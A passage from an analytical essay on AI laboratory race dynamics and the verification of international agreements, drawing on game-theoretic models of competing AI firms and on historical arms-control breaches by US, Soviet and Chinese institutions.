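| Two competing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three competing laboratories | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five competing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Three competing laboratories finish the race in 18 months, while under a common rule it would take 69 months. A unitary model misses this difference because it treats the national pace as the government's choice. A foreign observer who saw three American laboratories racing might conclude that Washington wanted that pace, when it came from competition between the companies.

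The 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose *κ* so that three competing laboratories would move at that speed, so the model is not evidence that real ones do. It estimates how much a common rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe if they did. The reduction is 69 percentage points when he starts from a 75 per cent chance, but 21 points when he starts from 25 per cent.

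The finding that laboratories race harder when there are more of them also depends on the table's assumption that adding a laboratory does not increase the industry's total danger if everyone spends the same share on research. Each laboratory is then responsible for less of the danger. If each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as more join, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five laboratories.

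Restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three companies cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction from binding all three. The companies would also break a joint pledge to go slowly, since each would gain by speeding up while the others kept to it. For the same reason, the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, would not slow the race in this model.

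### When would companies slow down unaided?

A government that cannot fully control its firms might not need to if they have enough reason to slow down on their own. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this. Each firm can change its development speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge improves at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge. If either firm's does, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

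A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's. Racing is faster than keeping level with safety by 1 − *g*. If both firms race, each therefore gains extra profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If one firm's rival is going to race anyway, its own decision to race is worth (1 − *g*)*α*. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises the danger of racing forever from a safe starting point. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the outcomes are these:

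| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or restraint |
| Above 1 | Restraint, but not unconditional racing |

The middle case resembles the trust dilemma between states. In one example with an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off keeping level with safety. But if its rival keeps racing, a leading firm races too, because it earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit rate by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, and at *g* = 0.9 the two thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But if safety has already fallen far enough behind, the leading firm may keep racing even against a rival that is willing to cooperate.

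Secrecy makes restraint harder because AI companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice until later that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh find that when danger is moderate, restraint survives only if this lag is short enough. When danger is low, restraint fails however short the lag is, and when danger is high, it can survive any lag. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies, such as staff from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. If those evaluators also reported to the government, it would have better grounds for telling a foreign partner that its companies were complying.

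Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They assume that companies care about a disaster only because it would reduce their profits. Firms that also cared about the wider harm would find restraint easier. They also assume that both firms can see exactly how far safety has advanced. If two firms disagreed about this, each could believe the other had started to race.

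Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are less hopeful about crowded industries. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well stay in and try to win. Tan found the same logic between states, and here it applies to firms within one country.

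Giving firms more resources always brings AGI closer in this model, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources may reduce the danger because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. A government that restricted chips to comply with an agreement might therefore make its industry safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms were competing.

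Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down if one firm can credibly commit to caution. Gan's result is less encouraging because the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. With *N* laboratories, rivals slow down near the starting point only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times each laboratory's value without it. For three laboratories the threshold is three, which is the ratio Gan uses, so only a large act of restraint affects rivals. Neither model has been tested on real companies' responses, and the size of the prize is unknown.

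In these models, companies also have a reason to want an agreement. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A president who wanted a treaty might find allies among the companies it would restrict. Their support would not guarantee compliance, because a company can want a rule for everyone and still gain by secretly breaking it.

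### A national rule with a foreign rival

A government strong enough to impose a common rule on its companies would still have to consider foreign companies. In his agreement paper, Gan adds a follower country that keeps racing. If the leader's laboratories adopt the 0.06 per cent research share that would suit them without foreign rivals, the follower overtakes them after about 13.6 months. They must spend at least 0.85 per cent to stay ahead until the end. At that share, the chance of a global catastrophe is 72 per cent, because the slow race leaves so much time for an accident abroad.

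The best common share that keeps the lead is 2.5 per cent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57 per cent, from 80 per cent if both countries race at full speed. So even a government with perfect control over its laboratories would have them use about 40 times as much of their computing power for research as they would choose together without a foreign rival.

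## Have parts of the Soviet and US governments broken arms limits?

Cold War arms control provides real breaches to compare with the hypothetical ones in these models. CIA chemists kept a poison that their president had ordered destroyed. The Soviet military built a radar where a treaty forbade it, and Soviet leaders ran a biological weapons programme despite promising not to have one. Testimony, defectors and archives have since revealed much about who gave the orders.

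### Eleven grams in a CIA freezer

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. On 14 February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, and ordered the destruction of all stocks not needed for defensive research. Five years later, CIA staff found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a storeroom. One CIA official estimated that this amount could kill at least 14,000 people if they swallowed it. The Senate's Church Committee questioned the people involved and published the hearings as *Intelligence Activities* (1976).

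The Army had held the CIA's stock at Fort Detrick, its biological laboratory in Maryland. The project was so secret that only two or three CIA officers at a time had access to it. Nathan Gordon, the chemist whose branch handled it, learned of Nixon's decisions from the newspapers. He drafted a memo suggesting that a private laboratory could hold the stock if the CIA's director wanted to keep it. By Gordon's account, his superior, Sidney Gottlieb, rejected the idea, and Gordon told the Army that the project was over. An Army project officer then called to offer him the toxin before listing the stock for destruction. Gordon consulted two colleagues, accepted the offer, put the toxin in a freezer and told nobody above him.

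Gordon argued that shellfish toxin was a chemical, that Nixon's announcements concerned military programmes, and that years of costly research had gone into making the toxin. The first argument fails because a memorandum that the White House sent to Richard Helms, the CIA's director, on 20 February 1970 also covered toxins made "by chemical synthesis". But the memorandum was secret, and Gordon never saw it. Helms doubted that it had gone further than his deputy, Thomas Karamessines.

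Helms and Karamessines testified that they had agreed to end the programme and that Karamessines had told Gottlieb so in person. Gottlieb later reported that he had carried out the instruction. Gordon, the chemist, testified that he never received an order to search for and destroy toxins, and that he would have been "a darned fool" to ignore one. He was relying on the press to learn what the agency was supposed to be doing. When Church asked Helms, the agency's director, who had told him that the toxins were gone, Helms replied that he had read it in the newspapers, "in addition to everything else".

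Neither Nixon nor Helms appears to have known of this breach. Secrecy made it hard for Nixon to check whether the CIA was complying. Helms had not told the officials who studied the policy for the White House that the CIA held such weapons, and he could not recall telling Nixon either.

Gottlieb's role is less certain. He destroyed some of his division's records before he retired, and Time's *Intelligence of dart guns and poisons* reported that he might refuse to answer the committee's questions. If he knew that Gordon had the toxin, at least one senior official tolerated the breach.

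It is also unclear how the Army lost track of the toxin. Unlike the CIA, the Defense Department had sent written orders to each laboratory and required inventories in return. Yet Fort Detrick's inventory of 17 February 1970 listed only a little over 2 grams. Robert Andrews, an adviser to the department's general counsel, inferred that the rest had left for the CIA a day earlier. But Gordon remembered the Army making its offer several days later. If he was right, the toxin was still at Fort Detrick when the staff counted their stocks, and they left it out. The containers bore an account number for CIA money, so the staff may have thought the toxin was not theirs to report.

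The toxin came to light because William Colby, a later director, kept telling employees to report anything questionable in the agency's past. One of them mentioned the Fort Detrick project in April 1975, and the search on 20 May followed. No foreign government helped discover the toxin.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States signed in 1972, became binding only in March 1975. For most of the five years, the material in Gordon's freezer therefore violated a presidential order but not a treaty in force. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation in the treaty talks, told the senators that other governments would believe that the country's leaders had not ordered the breach. But he expected those governments to be less willing to take American promises on trust and to ask for stronger oversight provisions. This forecast, made by an American four months after the discovery,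 is not evidence of how Moscow read the case.

### A radar facing the wrong way

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. A large radar can warn of an attack, but it may also help guide interceptors towards incoming warheads. The treaty therefore required each country to put new early-warning radars at the edge of its territory, facing outward.

Soviet planners had a gap in their radar coverage to the north-east. In *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), Michael Krepon explains that building at a permitted site, such as Norilsk in the far north, would have meant brutal weather and no roads or other infrastructure, while building inland near Krasnoyarsk was much easier. He quotes two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, who recall a long internal debate. Defence minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General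 Staff settled it on grounds of cost.

The Soviet government approved the plan in September 1979, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). Officials hoped to avoid trouble by classifying the radar as a space-tracking station, which the treaty allowed inland. It would have done some space tracking, but it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala.

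A unitary actor model can accommodate a breach that was ordered, as this one was, but it would explain the order by a national gain large enough to justify the risk, and the gain was small. Podvig judges that the gap, which remained after the Soviet Union collapsed, was not a serious problem. Only one type of American submarine missile could exploit it, and that type was unsuitable for a disarming first strike. The choice makes more sense as the decision of a military establishment that saved on construction and left diplomats to deal with the consequences. Savel'yev and Detinov say that nobody foresaw serious political trouble over the site, though as former insiders they have a reason to remember it that way.

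American satellites detected the radar in 1983 (Los Angeles Times, 1988), and Americans disagreed about its purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* describes an alarming possibility, that it could act as the "battle manager" of a nationwide missile defence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* gives a milder interpretation, that it was suited to filling the last gap in Soviet early warning and was of little use for tracking satellites.

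The milder view was correct. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a June 1986 CIA report that identified the radar's purpose and the reasons for its location, which were transport and money. The report stayed secret until 2000. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a defence specialist on the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in a note now held by the National Security Archive that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. Specialists on both sides had privately reached much the same conclusion, while Soviet officials kept denying the violation in public.

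The Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took members of the US Congress to the site in September 1987. They and their companions took more than 1,000 photographs. The next month, Mikhail Gorbachev offered to stop construction for a year, but Secretary of State George Shultz insisted on demolition.

Six senior Soviet officials, including the foreign and defence ministers and the head of the KGB, then proposed to bargain over the Krasnoyarsk site, which had been chosen to save money. In the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, dated 21 November 1987, they accused the United States of breaking the same treaty with radars in Greenland and Britain. They suggested extending the halt at Krasnoyarsk if the Americans stopped work in Britain and agreed to talks. As a last resort, they would dismantle the Krasnoyarsk equipment if both countries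 promised to stay in the treaty for ten years.

The American government was also divided over how to respond. In a July 1988 memorandum, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, national security adviser Colin Powell told President Reagan that some officials opposed calling the radar a "material breach", a more serious charge than the one Washington had already made. These officials pointed out that Soviet work seemed to have stopped and that Moscow had hinted it might dismantle the radar. About twenty senators had written to argue that the violation was clear. That same month a Soviet official, Viktor Karpov, was still saying that the radar would track "space objects", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

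Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze gave up this defence in September 1989, when he told Secretary of State James Baker that the Soviet Union had built an early-warning radar inland because it was more convenient and cheaper. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that he told the Soviet parliament in October that the radar was "an open violation". He added that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth.

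Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed the bargaining proposals two years before. The signature proves that Shevardnadze knew of the accusation. It is weaker evidence that he knew the accusation was true, since the proposals had "violations" in quotation marks and contained no admission of what the radar was for. Still, he had good reason by then to ask whether it was true. Gorbachev's generation tolerated the breach that Ustinov's had ordered, at least until they decided that a new arms treaty was worth more than the radar. How well Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues understood the legal problem in 1979 remains uncertain.

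### The programme that Gorbachev inherited

The Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it was almost impossible to verify. Leonard told the Church Committee that the United States joined knowing it could not find out what others were doing. American officials had already concluded that the country was safer without these weapons, whether or not anyone else gave them up. In terms of the two-by-two games, giving them up was a dominant strategy, so the officials did not need to trust Moscow.

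In the 1970s, members of the Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee, and the military's General Staff approved what amounted to a new germ weapons programme while their diplomats were agreeing to the ban on such weapons. Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as civilian, hid part of the programme. CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, describes Biopreparat's task as using genetic engineering to create disease strains that had never existed in nature.

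In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, counts more than 40 sites in Russia and Kazakhstan, and names the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, the Academy of Sciences, the Central Committee and the KGB among the participants. These bodies took part in the breach because the leadership had told them to and paid for it, which is strong evidence against explaining the breach simply by fragmentation within the government.

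Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet biological weapons programme, concluded that American disinformation about US germ weapons work had not influenced the Soviet decision to violate the convention. Such disinformation could have led Soviet leaders to believe that they were only matching American cheating. His testimony, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), draws on interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior scientists. The Central Committee papers available to him, from 1986 to 1992, contain no mention of the disinformation, but they begin more than a decade after the decision, so his conclusion rests mainly on the interviews.

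In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat. American intelligence analysts suspected an accident at the laboratory, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA consulted, doubted the evidence for one, according to documents at the National Security Archive. The dispute lasted for years.

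In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and began to describe the whole system. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) reconstructs Moscow's response from papers Katayev collected. On 5 January 1990, the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution. It proposed exchanging some information with the Americans and telling Western governments that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation.

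Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected five days later. He denied that there had been an accident and warned that an exchange would contradict every earlier statement that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons. Karpov, by then a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the passage the next day, calling it "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Katayev and a colleague complained that Karpov had had "no right to disclose" such information, even to the officials on his list. The military and the party staff therefore wanted to control what Soviet officials could discuss among themselves, as well as what foreigners were told.

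The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. The next day, at Gorbachev's request, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, wrote to him about the programme. Zaikov's account was selective, and Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to one another and to their president as well as to the world. Two days after the letter, Baker raised the subject with Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, who replied that he did not think it could be true but would check.

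Shevardnadze had also received Zaikov's letter, so he was probably not simply ignorant. In late July, officials met in Zaikov's office to write Shevardnadze's next answer. On 1 August he told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." He later alluded to the episode in his memoirs and wrote that lying was always unproductive.

Western governments handled the dispute quietly. President George H. W. Bush did not mention Pasechnik's evidence when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, when the future of Germany and Gorbachev's weakening position were pressing concerns. He raised the programme privately in June 1990. Long negotiations led to the first American and British visits to Soviet laboratories in January 1991, and the visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived.

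Historians agree that the Soviet biological weapons programme outlasted the decision to end it, but it is harder to say whether leaders were unwilling or unable to stop it. According to CISSM's summary of the history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, opponents thwarted Gorbachev's attempts to stop the work, and the same happened under Boris Yeltsin. Yeltsin decreed an end to offensive research on 11 April 1992. The encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program* quotes a 2012 verdict that the decree "was, however, not obeyed".

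If so, the military scientists carried on despite a president's clear public order. Gorbachev's case is more doubtful. He may not have known much before May 1990, and Hoffman considers his earlier role unclear. Afterwards he knew enough to demand a full account, yet his foreign minister still issued a false denial. Gorbachev was by then tolerating the breach, even if he feared what the armed forces would do if he confessed. Later governments also seem more likely to have tolerated secrecy than to have been too weak to end it. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported that Russia was still refusing outsiders access to three military laboratories two decades after the Soviet collapse.

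The evidence is weakest on top-level decisions and the Defence Ministry's work, where it would be most useful. Pasechnik and Alibek both worked for Biopreparat, whose managers were not cleared to know about decisions at the top. Zilinskas pointed out that the Defence Ministry ran the larger and more important part of the programme, about which outsiders knew almost nothing. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program: A History* (Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn, 2012) found that the American and British governments never obtained clear evidence that Gorbachev had succeeded in ending the programme.

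### Small breaches and large ones

| Breach | Origin | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| CIA toxin | Unseen by the president and the CIA's director | An internal search |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Ordered, then tolerated | Satellites |
| Soviet germ weapons | Ordered, then tolerated, and probably beyond Yeltsin's capacity to stop | Defectors |

A few chemists could hide 11 grams of toxin without money or permission, but nobody could build a ten-storey radar or a network of 40 laboratories that way. The size of a breach is therefore a clue to whether the government authorised it. In the earlier example of an undeclared training run, inspectors found a similar run under 20 per cent of honest governments, and the chance that a suspected government had cheated was only 14 per cent. If the run were so large that a rogue unit could manage it under only 2 per cent of honest governments, inspectors would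 find 19 innocent cases for every 30 guilty ones, and the chance of deliberate cheating would rise to 61 per cent.

A unitary actor model explains the two Soviet decisions to cheat fairly well. It does worse at explaining what came next, because it leaves out the possibility that a leader inherits a breach from people who still control the information about it. American pressure eventually led Soviet leaders to demolish the radar, which satellites could confirm. When pressed on germ weapons, the same leaders issued a denial that the officials responsible for the programme had helped to write.

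We cannot tell from these three cases how often governments break their promises, or how often a subordinate is to blame, because all three are breaches that came to light. Large breaches are easier for a rival to spot. Suppose that leaders ordered ten large breaches and subordinates committed ten small ones, and that rivals discovered 80 per cent of the large ones and 10 per cent of the small. Leaders would then have ordered eight of the nine known breaches, but only half of all twenty.

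The surviving evidence also covers the US case better than the Soviet one. Senators could question Gordon, Helms and Karamessines under oath within months of the discovery. Much of what historians know about the Soviet decisions comes from the papers of one official, Katayev, and from people who had left the system. If a Soviet chemist kept material against orders, he probably never had to explain it in public.

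## How far did China's arms companies and military follow its arms control promises?

Unlike the Soviet radar and germ weapons, which were government projects, many of the Chinese transfers that alarmed Washington in the 1980s and 1990s were sales by companies that needed the money. *Chasing the Dragon* (Medeiros 2005) traces this need to Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms. The state told its nuclear and aerospace industries to raise much of their own funding, so they looked for foreign customers to keep their factories open. Until the mid-1970s, China had often given weapons away to friendly governments and revolutionary movements. In the 1980s it sold them to both sides in the Iran-Iraq War, and *Chinese Arms Exports* (Medeiros and Gill 2000) puts its earnings from the two countries at about $8 billion.

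### Who sold the weapons

Military trading companies, such as Poly Technologies, belonged to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and could sell from PLA stockpiles. Defence-industry companies belonged to the state and sold what state factories made. For years each industry approved its own exports. The Ministry of Nuclear Industry, for example, decided what its trading firms could sell, and it wanted the foreign currency from those sales.

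The Foreign Ministry negotiated China's arms control promises but had little power over these companies. In the late 1980s some of them began asking the ministry how a sale might affect foreign relations, and a high-level group began to review sensitive military exports. But Medeiros found that the ministry was seldom the strongest participant. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1996) cites a blunter account, "Beijing's Defense Establishment" by John Lewis, Hua Di and Xue Litai (1991), in which officers with family connections to top leaders controlled arms sales and did not have to answer to the Foreign Ministry. Such connections make it harder to judge what "Beijing" knew, because an exporter who ignored the diplomats could still tell a relative in the leadership about a sale privately.

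One early sale is hard to explain as national policy. In 1982 a Chinese shipment of heavy water, which some nuclear reactors need, reached India, China's main regional adversary, through an international broker, for use in India's nuclear weapons programme. In the same period, Pakistan received a Chinese design for a nuclear weapon, and Medeiros writes that China's most senior leaders presumably made that decision. National policy explains three later sales better than the sale to India, but less clearly than the transfer to Pakistan.

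| Sale | When | Reported payments | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 36 CSS-2 missiles to Saudi Arabia | 1987 | $3–3.5 billion | Criticism, but no sanctions |
| M-11 missile parts, and perhaps whole missiles, to Pakistan | Contract in 1988, deliveries reported from 1991 to 1995 | $83 million in 1992, and $15 million agreed in 1994 | Sanctions in 1991 and 1993, both lifted after new promises |
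| 5,000 ring magnets to Pakistan | December 1994 to mid-1995 | About $70,000 | A pause in export loans, but no sanctions |

### A sale too large to miss

Saudi Arabia turned to China for CSS-2 missiles after the US Congress refused to let it buy more F-15 fighters. Prince Bandar, its ambassador in Washington, negotiated the deal secretly in Beijing. The missile could fly at least 2,500 kilometres. China had designed it to carry a nuclear warhead, but both governments told the United States that the missiles in this deal carried conventional warheads.

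The Congressional Research Service describes a debate over whether China's leaders controlled such exports. Some analysts thought profit-seeking and decentralisation had weakened the government's control. Others replied that leaders might overlook minor sales, but not one that could damage relations with Washington. They added that China had no private defence firms, and that the government could suppress dissidents and criminals when it wanted to. Reason's *China* (1992), a polemical article about China's "arms mafia", quotes an American official as saying that a secret intelligence study had concluded that covert arms sales were official policy.

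For the Saudi missiles, the second view is much more convincing. The foreign minister, Wu Xueqian, publicly defended the sale in April 1988 and said the Saudis had promised not to use the missiles first. China also had a diplomatic motive, because Saudi Arabia was one of the few countries that still recognised Taiwan. The leadership could have known about the deal early even if some diplomats learned of it late. The sale did not break a promise, since China made its first commitment on missile exports four years later. Washington moderated its criticism, partly because it valued China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

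### The M-11 and its loopholes

That first commitment concerned the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of voluntary guidelines that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for selling Pakistan technology for the M-11, a missile close to this limit. Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing that November and announced, with no Chinese official beside him, that China intended to observe the guidelines. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said only that China "may consider" observing them. China made a firmer statement four days later, followed by a letter from its foreign minister. The United States lifted the sanctions in March 1992.

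By December, American analysts had reportedly seen about two dozen M-11s in Pakistan. The United States imposed new sanctions on 11 Chinese organisations in August 1993. It lifted them after a joint statement in October 1994, in which China agreed not to export any ground-to-ground missile "inherently capable" of exceeding the limits. This ended the argument about the M-11's range, but the promise covered only complete missiles, while both rounds of sanctions had been for parts and technology. In June 1995, the press reported a CIA finding that China had recently sent Pakistan more parts.

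China denied supplying M-11s, so it did not need to claim that its leaders were unaware of the sales. One innocent explanation for some of the deliveries is that the exporter, China Precision Machinery Import and Export Corporation, had signed its contract in 1988, before the government promised anything. But the United States had named the company in its 1991 sanctions, and the company was under the direct control of the State Council, China's cabinet, which Premier Li Peng led. After 1991 the leaders may have failed to stop a particular shipment, but they could hardly have been unaware of the trade, and they at least tolerated it.

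China's leaders may also have ordered some of the arms deliveries. The delivery reported in November 1992 came two months after President George H. W. Bush announced the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, which Beijing considered a breach of an American promise. If the delivery was retaliation, a unitary actor model could easily explain it, but no public evidence proves that motive.

The American government was divided too. The Commerce Department supported Hughes and Martin Marietta, which wanted to export satellites and lobbied against the 1993 sanctions. According to press reports, most American intelligence analysts believed that more than 30 complete missiles were in Pakistan, but they had photographs only of the crates. By law, a finding that China had sold complete missiles would have required harsher penalties, so Washington had its own reasons to remain uncertain.

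### Five thousand magnets at $14 each

The state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation reportedly sold ring magnets to a laboratory at Kahuta, Pakistan, that international inspectors could not visit. The magnets help support the spinning cylinders in centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and American law required sanctions if it had "willfully" helped Pakistan's weapons programme.

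In May 1996, Secretary of State Warren Christopher found ample evidence of a Chinese nuclear sale but no proof that senior officials in Beijing knew of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*. Chinese negotiators would neither confirm nor deny the sale, but said any such deal would have been routine and unlikely to interest top officials. China avoided sanctions by promising not to assist nuclear facilities closed to inspectors.

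The claim of ignorance is plausible here. The whole order cost about $70,000, and manufacturers use similar magnets in stereos and windscreen wipers. The magnets weren't on the treaty's list of controlled equipment, so an honest official who checked the list would have found nothing wrong. The National Security Archive (2004) suggests that the central authorities may have lost control of firms as China's market economy became more complex.

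But CIA director John Deutch reportedly thought that Chinese officials at some level had approved the sale. According to a Hoover Institution account, the nuclear corporation told American diplomats in January 1996 that it had "no information" about the magnets, although American intelligence had intercepted details of the transfer. This is good evidence that the company lied but weaker evidence about the premier, because the industry had long approved its own exports, and the officials who approved this one might have been the company's own. However, by the time Christopher made his decision, China's leaders had known of the accusation for months and still refused to confirm the sale.

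The American test also gave Chinese leaders a reason not to find out about such sales. Suppose a sale is worth 1 to China, sanctions would cost it 10, and the United States discovers half of all sales. If the leaders know of the sale, they stop it, because allowing it would bring an average loss of 5 from sanctions for a gain of 1. If they don't know, China keeps the 1 and faces no sanctions. An office that told the leaders about every export would therefore leave them worse off. A foreign government can remove the advantage of not knowing by penalising a state for having no such office, or by rewarding it for creating one.

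### From private orders to published rules

In 1997 the United States offered a reward of this kind. It would put a dormant 1985 agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation into effect only if China issued rules on nuclear exports. Until then, China had relied mostly on internal orders that foreigners could not read, and American diplomats were unsure whether some of its lists of controlled goods existed. Chinese officials told Medeiros in interviews that the ring magnet sale had shown them how inadequate this system was. That supports the claim that the leaders had not known of the sale, although the officials had good reason to tell an American researcher this even if it was untrue.

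Medeiros and Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, date the main rules as follows:

| Rules on exports of | Issued | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | December 1995, expanded March 1997 | China was preparing to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Nuclear equipment and technology | September 1997 | A summit with the United States was approaching |
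| Nuclear goods that also have civilian uses | June 1998 | These rules filled a gap in the 1997 rules |
| Missile technology | August 2002 | New American sanctions had come first, and a summit was two months away |
| Biological goods that also have civilian uses | October 2002 | The same summit was days away |

China issued rules faster when a treaty specified what to control. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains detailed lists, and China published its first chemical rules within three years of signing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has much less detail on export controls, and China took five years to publish rules on nuclear equipment. Even a government that wants to comply may need precise instructions for its customs officers.

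In 1997 China also published its first rules on exports of conventional weapons, but without a list of the weapons covered. A reorganisation the next year abolished the agency that enforced them. When Medeiros and Gill wrote in 2000, the government had not formally named a successor, which left it less clear than before who could stop a sale.

From 1998 the PLA also had to give up its businesses. Medeiros and Gill could not tell whether this would reduce illegal exports. Companies that lost their military owners lost some of the personal connections that had helped them avoid controls, but they also had to replace lost income. Giving up the businesses probably did little to prevent more sales like those of the M-11s or the magnets, because the companies involved in those cases belonged to state industries rather than to the PLA.

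The government also built a staff to apply the rules. By 2005 the Foreign Ministry's arms control department kept a database of about 300 foreign buyers and helped decide which exports to license. The Commerce Ministry, which led licensing, had only eight to ten people in the division that handled exports of sensitive goods, while its American counterpart had a few hundred. Between 400,000 and 500,000 Chinese companies had general trading rights. The Commerce Ministry was also responsible for promoting exports.

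### What improved, and what continued

China's arms exports fell by 75 per cent between 1990 and 1998, but this is poor evidence of restraint. Medeiros and Gill attribute the fall mainly to buyers who wanted more advanced weapons than China could make. China's arms control promises also contributed by restricting exports of ballistic and cruise missiles, which were among its most competitive products.

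Chinese companies' sales are a better sign of change. Medeiros found that China's help to foreign nuclear and missile programmes was extensive in the 1980s and early 1990s but then narrowed. Kan describes a shift from hardware towards technical help, which is harder to classify as a violation. In 2003 Chinese officials stopped a shipment to North Korea of a chemical used to extract plutonium from spent nuclear fuel.

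They stopped that shipment because American intelligence had told them about it. Medeiros considered enforcement by far the weakest part of the system. By April 2005 the government had publicised only two cases of punishing exporters, and Commerce Ministry officials seemed unwilling to investigate large, influential state companies. Such a government can truthfully say it did not know about a sale, but this is partly because it employs few investigators and limits whom they can investigate. China applied to join the missile control regime in 2004 but did not get in. An Arms Control Association article judged that China's laws were much better, but reported that the member governments all wanted China to block more sensitive exports.

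American officials continued to find breaches. In 2004 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency testified that Chinese organisations were still involved in nuclear and missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran, "in some cases" without the government's knowledge. Kan points out that this implies the government knew about other cases. From 2009 to early 2015, the Obama administration imposed sanctions over Chinese weapons proliferation 18 times. These sanctions show that the trade continued, but not whether it grew, because their number also depends on how hard American officials looked for violations.

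Some transfers were clearly state policy, which better control over companies does not prevent. In May 2004, shortly before joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China signed a contract to build Pakistan a second nuclear power reactor. The group's rules would have forbidden a new deal on those terms once China was a member.

### Twelve days of silence

Other parts of China's government sometimes seemed not to know what its armed forces were doing. On 11 January 2007, China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, about 530 miles above the Earth, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Anti-Satellite Weapon Test*. No treaty banned such tests, but Chinese diplomats had long campaigned against weapons in space. The Foreign Ministry did not confirm the test until 23 January, when its spokesman said China had "nothing to hide".

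The Carnegie Endowment (2007) concluded a month later that the Foreign Ministry had probably known nothing in advance, and that President Hu Jintao might have been the only person outside the military units involved who knew. Minnick (2009) quotes a description of the ministry as "completely caught off guard" by an American protest, even though the protest came several days after the test. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Motives and Implications Behind China's ASAT Test*, interviews in Beijing strongly suggested an earlier case in 2004, when the navy did not tell the Foreign Ministry that a nuclear submarine would pass through Japanese waters.

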